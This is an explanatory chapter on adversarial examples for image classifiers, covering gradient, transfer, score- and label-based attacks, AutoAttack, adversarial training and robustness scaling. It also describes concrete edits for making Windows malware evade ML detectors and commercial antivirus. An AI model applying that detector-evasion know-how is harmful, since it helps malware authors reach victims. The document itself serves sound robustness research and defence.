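Take a linear model with two features and weights $w = (2, -1)$, where a positive score means class $+1$. The input $x = (0.6, 0.3)$ belongs to that class and has a score of $2 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.9$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers the first feature and raises the second, both by $\varepsilon$, and reduces the score by $3\varepsilon$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore $0.9/3 = 0.3$. At $\varepsilon = 0.35$ the altered input is $(0.25, 0.65)$, its score is $-0.15$, and the model misclassifies it.

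The direction of the attack depends on the norm. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the adversary moves along $w$ itself and reaches the boundary at $(0.24, 0.48)$, a distance of $0.9/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.40$. An adversary who can change only one feature must lower the first by 0.45.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the $\ell_\infty$ rule to a network:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

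Training already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Extending backpropagation one step further, to the input, gives the gradient with respect to the input, so FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear model, it finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and a step that uses the full budget may reach a point where the gradient is quite different.

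Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each coordinate. In the example with two features and a step of 0.2, the first step leads to $(0.4, 0.5)$, with a score of 0.3. The second leads to $(0.2, 0.7)$, where each feature has changed by 0.4 in total, and the projection brings it back to $(0.25, 0.65)$, the same answer as before. In a network, the two methods usually differ after the first step.

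PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget. A network's loss surface has many local peaks, so an adversary who starts from several points and keeps the best result is less likely to settle on a poor one. An earlier version, the Basic Iterative Method, always starts from $x$ itself, but it was still highly effective against undefended networks. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, recall that three steps of 0.01 could reduce the accuracy of the leading ImageNet classifiers of the time to about 2 percent.

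The step size is hard to choose. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly more thorough than a short one. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a coordinate. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of iterations.

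### What to maximise

The usual choice of $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The network gets its probabilities from raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the expression is close to 0 too. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct. Then the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 0.28. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged, but that sum falls to 0.00005. With a factor of 1,000, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The adversary then has no direction to follow, even though the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier.

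Carlini and Wagner proposed an objective in 2017 that works on the logits directly. Their attack looks for a small change by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p^p + c\cdot\max\Big(z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The second term measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. It drops to zero once the image is misclassified, and from then on the search only shrinks $\delta$. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh(v)+1)$ and search over $v$, which can take any value.

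PGD can use the same margin as its loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. This loss still grows with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In the example with logits 5, 4 and 1, the margin loss is $-1$ and the DLR loss is $-1/4$. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the margin loss to $-10$ but leaves the DLR loss at $-1/4$.

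The choice of loss turned out to matter more than the choice of step. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over the models in their study that had been built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With cross-entropy, the best version of ordinary PGD left 54.8 percent and Auto-PGD left 54.0. With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD left 48.5. (Lower figures mean a stronger attack.)

### The four parts of AutoAttack

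Any single attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's robustness. Croce and Hein therefore combined four into a standard test, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, aiming for any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 model the untargeted version left 49.4 percent accuracy and the targeted one 37.5.
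- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified point instead of the highest loss. It treats the decision boundary as locally flat, steps onto it, and keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The first three run for 100 iterations each time. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it.

Results for four models show why it helps to have different kinds of attack. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained two of the models, one on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. Atzmon and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues each built one of the others, using their own defences. The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly under attack, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

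| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Madry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result and the ensemble adds little. On Atzmon's, the cross-entropy attack barely works because the logits are so large that almost every coordinate of the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by a constant is enough to make the attack work. On Xiao's model, FAB finds no adversarial examples and the gradient-free attack does best. The ensemble still does two points better than that attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

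In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, as a minimum test. For all but one of 49 models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for the exception the two figures differed by 0.03 points. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models and listed the best known result for each beside AutoAttack's. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) keeps AutoAttack's components but replaces the fixed selection with an automatic search for a good combination.

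### Partial access: attacking a surrogate

An adversary without the parameters can't compute the target's gradient, but can run PGD against a surrogate trained on similar data and submit the result to the target. Using the target's outputs as training labels requires querying it, but the surrogate then learns to reproduce the target's mistakes too.

A surrogate doesn't have to match the target's weights exactly. Suppose the adversary's surrogate for the two-feature model has weights $(1.5, -1.2)$ instead of $(2, -1)$. The weights have the right signs, so the surrogate gives the correct $\ell_\infty$ direction. But an adversary who stops at the surrogate's boundary changes each feature by only 0.2 and reaches $(0.4, 0.5)$, which the target still classifies correctly with a score of 0.3. Using the full budget of 0.35 gives $(0.25, 0.65)$, which the target misclassifies. Because the two boundaries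 lie in different places, an attack meant for transfer should maximise the loss and not stop at the surrogate's first error. Sheatsley and colleagues also make this point.

According to Biggio and Roli, the first transfer experiments, in 2013, used the same learning algorithm for the surrogate and the target and changed only the training data. Transfer between different algorithms came later. Surrogates also help an adversary who has full access to a model with no gradient. For example, a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so the adversary can attack a smooth imitation of the tree instead.

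Transfer attacks need almost no queries at the moment of attack. However, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that these attacks often require a carefully designed surrogate or even part of the target's training data, and that a defender can resist them by training on adversarial examples from several fixed models. Training a surrogate for ImageNet also takes a lot of computation.

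### Partial access: searching with scores

If the target returns a score for each class, the adversary can measure the loss at any chosen input and estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,072 queries per step. Early attacks used fewer queries by sampling random directions instead, but they still needed many.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. It builds on the observation that successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks push nearly every pixel value to one end of its permitted range, so the adversary only has to choose between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ for each. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of $\pm\varepsilon$ in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the whole square to $+\varepsilon$ or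 $-\varepsilon$ in each channel, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and undoes it otherwise. The squares start at 5 percent of the image's area and get smaller as the search continues.

Squares help because image networks usually begin with convolutional filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. A square block of changed pixels covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, a common image network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

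Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 10,000 queries each. The three networks had no defence.

| Network | Failures, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.05 | Mean and median queries | Failures, $\ell_2$ budget 5 | Mean and median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 and 24 | 7.1% | 1,100 and 385 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 and 11 | 0.7% | 616 and 170 |
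| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 and 1 | 0.8% | 377 and 109 |

A median of 1 means that the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. The query counts cover only successful attacks, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is large, at nearly 13 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Still, these results show that hiding the parameters does not protect an ordinary network. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 73 queries would take about two and a half seconds.

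Gradient access helps more against defended networks. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack left 53.1 percent accuracy after 5,000 queries, while the gradient attacks left about 44 percent after 100 iterations. On Madry's MNIST network, Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 20,000 queries and 50 restarts per image, which can add up to a million queries for one digit, and it came within 0.12 points of the best full-access attack known for that network. On another adversarially trained network, it beat the best known full-access attack, leaving 92.58 percent accuracy compared with 93.33 percent.

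Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks because they missed adversarial examples, as gradient attacks often do when a defence masks its gradients. Having less information is not an advantage, since an adversary with full access can run Square Attack too.

### Partial access: walking along the boundary with labels

Many services return only the predicted label, and for most inputs a small change does not alter it. The label is informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip it. Label-only attacks therefore start with a misclassified input, however far it is from the original, and move along the boundary towards the original.

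The Boundary Attack did this by trial and error, proposing random moves and discarding those that restored the correct label. HopSkipJump uses the failed moves too, since a direction that restores the correct label is as informative as one that does not. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the adversary first adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the noisy image and the original to find a point on the boundary. Each round after that has three stages.

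1. The adversary sends $B$ slightly altered copies of the boundary point $x_t$, each moved a distance $r$ in a random direction $u_b$, and records $\phi = +1$ if the copy is misclassified and $-1$ if it is not. The average $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi(x_t + r u_b)\,u_b$ estimates the direction that leads deepest into the wrong class.
2. The adversary takes a step in that direction, shortening it if necessary until the new point is misclassified.
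3. A binary search between the new point and the original image finds the boundary again, now usually closer to the original.

Four probes from a point on the two-feature model's boundary illustrate the first stage. Moving right (raising the first feature) or down (lowering the second) gives the correct label, and moving left or up gives the wrong one. Multiplying each move by $+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct gives $(-1,0)$ twice and $(0,1)$ twice, for an average of $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The true direction is $(-2, 1)$, about 18 degrees away. An $\ell_\infty$ attack needs only the signs of the components, which are already correct. In 3,072 dimensions, a few probes give a much less accurate estimate, so the adversary needs far more of them.

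Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate's average direction approaches that of the true gradient as $r$ shrinks, provided the boundary is smooth and $x_t$ lies on it. The second condition is why every round ends with a binary search. They also prove that the version with exact gradients converges, but only to a point that no small move along the boundary improves, so a closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere. In their experiments, HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack and other label-only methods, and *Back in Black* also reports that it makes smaller changes and has a higher success rate. Its queries come in batches of near-identical images, which an operator may notice.

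The three kinds of access differ in how much information the attacker gets from each computation. One backward pass through a CIFAR-10 network gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input values. One score query gives the loss at a single point, and one label query answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the input is misclassified. All three can lead to adversarial examples, so less access mostly means that an attack needs more computation.

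### Why one attack fools many models

A surrogate attack works because two networks that share no parameters often make the same mistake on the same altered image. Errors caused by chance, such as noise in one training run, should not coincide like this. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks have learned the same real patterns in the data, which the adversary reverses.

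They define a feature as any function $g$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of $\pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed change, $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,g(x+\delta)] > 0$. The example with 26 features contains both kinds. After scaling, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.86 with the label, which falls to 0.64 under a budget of 0.25. For each weak feature the correlation falls from 0.32 to $-0.08$, so it is useful but non-robust. Nothing in ordinary training discourages use of the weak features. Any two models fitted to those data will rely on them, and a shift that reverses them for one model will reverse them for the other.

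To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class $t$ at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as $t$. They then stored the altered image with the label $t$, so a dog might be labeled "ship" and a truck "cat". A new network trained only on this set predicted the true labels of unaltered test images with good accuracy. The small perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in real ships and cats.

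A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that the perturbations also added a trace of the target's visible appearance. It replaces each class with a fixed other class, so that every dog might become a "cat". The visible shapes then predict the label, but by a rule that is false for real images, so a network that learned the shapes would label clean dogs as cats. The new network still learned to use the non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* takes this as evidence that a network can learn these features even when the visible ones point to another class.

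Ilyas and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last layer of internal features matched those of the training image. The resulting set contains mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training, had good accuracy on clean images and substantial accuracy under attack. When the source was an ordinary network, the same procedure gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the source, so the effect was not simply a transfer of one network's weights.

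*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts this as the explanation of transfer across architectures and training sets. It also draws on an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images tested. This complicates the idea that no person can see the patterns, since some may be faint to human eyes but still meaningful.

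Non-robust features cannot account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran of adversarial examples that do not use them, and from which no network can learn anything about clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. A second network is likely to learn the same patterns that help classify real images, but there is no particular reason for it to share a blind spot that depends on the first network's weights. On this view, non-robust features explain the attacks that transfer, and bugs may explain many of those that do not. The proportion of each kind among the adversarial examples that PGD finds matters for defence, because removing non-robust features from the training data would not fix the bugs.

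### Programs that must still run

So far the adversary could adjust every input value independently. In a Windows program one misplaced byte can stop the file from running, and malware that doesn't run is useless to its author. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, replace the sum $x + \delta$ with a function $h(x; \delta)$ that applies only safe edits:

$$\max_\delta\ L\big(h(x;\delta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\delta) \leq \varepsilon.$$

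The vector $\delta$ now holds the settings of the edits, such as which bytes to insert, and $g$ measures their size in a way that suits the domain. For programs, $g$ is the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced.

The file format gives the adversary several places to make changes. Every Windows program begins with a header for the obsolete operating system DOS, and Windows reads only two items in it: the letters "MZ" at the start and a number that gives the location of the real header. The adversary can overwrite the rest. They can also push the real header further down the file by changing that number, then fill the gap. Outside the headers, they can append bytes to the end of the file, use the empty space between sections, or add a new section. They can also rewrite the code itself by swapping instructions or adding some that never run.

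Gradients are harder to use on such files. A detector that reads raw bytes first turns each byte into a vector, and the gradient may point to a place in that vector space that matches no byte. Demetrio and colleagues replace the editable bytes one at a time with the real byte that best follows the gradient. When the detector has no usable gradient, they run a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate edits. It inserts pieces copied from harmless programs, which saves queries because the adversary does not have to optimise each byte. An earlier method trained a learning agent to choose edits and needed thousands of queries. Its edits could also break the program, so every candidate had to be run in an isolated environment to check that it still worked. Files built against a local detector also got past some commercial antivirus products.

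An edit must also affect something the detector measures. Biggio and Roli give the example of a detector that monitors a program's behavior as it runs. Adding code that never runs will not change this detector's output, though it may work well against a detector that analyzes the file itself. An adversary with partial access therefore has to learn what kind of features the target uses before starting any search.

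Other domains have their own permitted edits. For spam, the budget can be the number of words changed. Someone attacking an Android malware detector can add permissions or calls to system functions that the app doesn't need. Small additive noise works on audio, much as it does on images.

### No attack is best everywhere

Most evaluations rely on a few well-known attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues asked whether these are the strongest. They split eight known full-access attacks into components and recombined these. The components were four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient across features, three norms, four rules for taking steps, an optional random start and an optional $\tanh$ substitution. This gives $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$ attacks, 568 of them new. They ran all 576 on seven datasets covering phishing sites, network intrusions, malware, handwritten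 digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 images.

They also included computing time in the adversary's budget, which they measured as the norm of the adversarial example plus $\theta$ times the time needed to make it, with $\theta$ between 0 and 2. For each budget, they recorded the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produced. They then ranked the attacks by how closely each one followed this lower limit over the whole range of budgets, and no attack matched it at every budget.

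Some common choices did poorly. The best $\ell_2$ attack brought an undefended MNIST classifier below 1 percent accuracy with half the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The best $\ell_\infty$ attack needed a change of 0.22 to do the same, compared with 0.24 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 0.29 for PGD. The $\tanh$ substitution did worse in all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved it. A random start usually helped, except under an $\ell_0$ budget, where it uses up most of the budget before the search begins.

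How similar the attack rankings were across datasets depended on the norm. The $\ell_0$ rankings were much alike on most datasets, and the $\ell_2$ rankings were moderately alike. The $\ell_\infty$ rankings agreed most between similar tasks. They were almost the same for the two network intrusion datasets, and the digit and clothing datasets also closely matched each other. The CIFAR-10 rankings did not resemble those of any other dataset under any norm. Counting the time an attack took hardly affected the $\ell_\infty$ rankings but reordered the $\ell_0$ ones.

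Adversarial training changed the ranking of attacks the most. On MNIST, with an $\ell_2$ budget and time not counted, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. A developer who picks an attack because it works well on undefended networks may therefore test a defence with one of the weaker attacks.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat DLR in 96 percent of comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and they suggest that it does well because the defender trained against it. This seems to contradict Croce and Hein on the choice of loss, but it agrees with their own figures for Madry's CIFAR-10 network. Cross-entropy left that network with 44.8 percent accuracy, while the untargeted DLR loss, the version Sheatsley and colleagues used, left it with 46.0. The targeted version lowered accuracy to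 44.3. DLR's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. Across all the models Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

For the rankings on phishing, intrusion and malware data, Sheatsley and colleagues altered the numerical features freely within a norm and did not require that a working web page, network connection or program could have the altered values. Adding that requirement could change the order again.

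## Training a model to resist attack, and proving that it does

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the current model at each training step, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered inputs. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2018, as an attempt to solve the designer's problem stated earlier, which is to choose $\theta$ to minimize the expected value of the maximum loss an attack can cause within the budget.

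The designer can only estimate the inner maximum by running an attack, which may miss it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and guarantees nothing about the result. Other methods give guarantees, but so far they have greatly reduced accuracy.

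### One training step

One step of adversarial training on images goes as follows.

1. The designer draws a batch of labelled images and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. With $\theta$ held fixed, PGD moves each image towards higher loss.
3. The designer computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, takes its gradient with respect to $\theta$, and moves $\theta$ a little way downhill.

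*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255, which is common practice on CIFAR-10. It estimates that a training step with this attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

The third stage treats the altered image as a constant, although it depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the altered image is the worst one, because the gradient of the loss at that image is then also the gradient of the maximum loss. If the attack found only a milder image, the step may not reduce the loss on the worst one.

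The two-feature model from the discussion of attacks shows how training on altered inputs differs from ordinary training. Its weights are $(2, -1)$, and under a budget of 0.35 the adversary moves the input $(0.6, 0.3)$ to $(0.25, 0.65)$, where the score is $-0.15$ and the label is wrong. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ and a step size of 1, training on the altered input adds $0.537 \times (0.25, 0.65)$ to the weights, which become $(2.13, -0.65)$. The lowest score the adversary can now reach is $+0.11$, so no allowed change to this input makes the model mislabel it. An ordinary step on the unaltered input would give $(2.17, -0.91)$ and leave the worst score at $-0.05$. The adversarial step mostly shrinks the second weight, which the attacker was using to lower the score, whereas the ordinary step mostly increases the first.

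### The strength of the inner attack

Most of the computation goes into the repeated gradient steps, so researchers have tried using only one. This can produce similar robustness. On the RobustBench leaderboard, two small networks trained with fast methods have robust accuracies of 43.2 and 43.9 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost the same as the 44.0 percent of Madry and colleagues' larger network.

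But training with one-step attacks sometimes fails suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a run with a budget of 16/255 in which robust accuracy against PGD collapsed in the ninth epoch (pass through the training data). For one of the one-step methods that Lin tested, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00 percent at the largest budget.

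A one-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. If the loss instead peaks halfway to the edge of the budget and returns to its starting value at the edge, the attack jumps past the peak and produces a harmless image. The parameters adapt to that image, and the peak remains. Lin calls perturbed images that fail to mislead the classifier "abnormal" adversarial examples and finds that they are closely tied to the onset of the collapse. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. The network ends up with what Lin calls a pseudo-robust shortcut, a way of defeating the one-step attack without becoming robust. Lin proposes either penalising the abnormal examples or perturbing the network's weights during training so that it cannot rely on the shortcut.

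A designer who measures robustness with the attack used in training will not notice the collapse, because accuracy against that attack stays high. Running multi-step PGD on a few held-out images after each epoch reveals the collapse.

The inner attack can remain weak even with more steps, because the loss it maximises may be the wrong target. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that adversarial training should not be cast as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises exactly what the designer minimises. For example, an input's correct class might be the first of three. At one allowed point the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and at another 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The cross-entropy loss is 1.08 at the first point, which the network classifies correctly, and 0.80 at the second, which it misclassifies. An attack that maximises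 cross-entropy selects the first point, so the designer trains the network on that instead of on the misclassified one.

### Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

Madry's objective uses only altered images. TRADES, a widely used alternative that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has a separate term for clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

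KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, regardless of the label. Both terms are necessary because a network that gave every image the same output would minimise the second.

Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\beta = 1$, the total is 0.33, and about a third of it comes from the clean image. With $\beta = 5$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 1.24, and less than a tenth comes from the clean image. By setting $\beta$, the designer chooses a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the example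 with 26 features made exact. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, raising a similar weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy for both sizes of network tested.

### When to stop

In ordinary image classification, training for longer seldom does much harm. In adversarial training, however, Robey describes how robust accuracy on test images typically peaks soon after the designer first lowers the learning rate, then declines. This slow decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, is called robust overfitting. It can occur with a strong inner attack, whereas in catastrophic overfitting a weak inner attack abruptly fails. Lin finds that in both, as in ordinary overfitting, the network memorises particular training patterns too thoroughly.

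The simplest defence is early stopping. The designer attacks held-out images throughout training and keeps the parameters that gave the highest robust accuracy on them. The model from the 2020 paper that popularised early stopping has 53.4 percent robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.1 percent for the original TRADES model and 44.0 percent for Madry's. Its network is twice as wide as the other two, so early stopping may not account for all of the improvement. Designers also average the parameters over recent training steps, or train on so many generated images that each appears only a few times and the network has less to memorise.

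### Why robustness needs more data

Robust overfitting suggests that the usual training sets are too small to train a robust model. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 why a data set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robust accuracy.

In one example, the data have 3,072 features, each equal to the label $y = \pm 1$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as the weights. The adversary can change every feature by 0.5, which halves the means but cannot reverse their signs. With the exact means as weights, the learner would make almost no errors, even under attack, so these data don't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

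| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | about 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | about 99.8% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On a clean input their errors largely cancel, so the score is usually right. The attack, however, lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, a sum of absolute values, so every noisy weight helps the adversary, whatever its sign. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a Gaussian model where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features to become robust.

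Results on photographs are consistent with this. The following RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 all use WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and is sixteen times as wide as a basic network. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced at 8/255.

| Additional training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Additional images, not generated | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
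| 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training recipes changed too, so data alone does not explain the differences. Still, the 2020 models come from the same paper and differ by almost nine points. Fifty million good generated images raised robust accuracy more than 100 million poorer ones did, and also raised clean accuracy.

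Larger networks are also more robust. With the same 100 million generated images, a small 18-layer network reaches 58.5 percent robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63.4 and a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 66.1. Without additional data, small networks stay near 50 percent even with newer methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 81.1 percent clean and 50.1 percent robust accuracy for an 18-layer network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the parameters as well as the inputs during training.

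### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images, measured by a statistical distance between generated and real pictures.

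According to the fit, the size of the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases, but if the images are poor, more of the budget should go to the network. Earlier leading models had been too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6 percent robust accuracy with the same training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7 percent. With a larger budget, including 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record of 73.7 percent.

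Bartoldson and colleagues' formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, whatever the resources. To find out why, they had three people classify the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. The raters' accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole altered test set would be 90.5 percent. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because nothing recognisable remained or the picture now clearly showed something else. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake.

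This undermines the assumption behind the budget, that a change of 8/255 cannot alter the true label. It apparently can for about 7 percent of the test images. Faint patterns fool a network trained in the ordinary way, but an attack has to change what the picture shows to fool a robust one. Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimated human score to 96.5 percent.

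The agreement between the predicted limit and the human score is strikingly close, but it may not hold up. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so an attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy more. By the formula, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, a billion times the $10^{21}$ or so used to train the record model, and an extrapolation that long can easily miss by several points. More practically, relying on growth alone is impractical, because the same computation would occupy 25,000 modern graphics processors for about 3,000 years.

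### Where results stand

In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues still leads on CIFAR-10, with 93.7 percent clean and 73.7 percent robust accuracy. Adding MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, to this model raises its AutoAttack score to 75.3 percent. However, an attack that uses a smooth substitute for the operator when computing gradients lowers the modified model's robust accuracy to 73.1 percent, slightly below that of the model without the operator. The same happened to the two other MeanSparse models tested this way, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a collection of the same size with 100 classes. The apparent gain seems to have come from MeanSparse making AutoAttack less effective. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's leading model has 75.2 percent clean and 42.7 percent robust accuracy.

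*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports further gains from replacing the last layer of leading models with one that compares distances. Wang tested on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the ranking.

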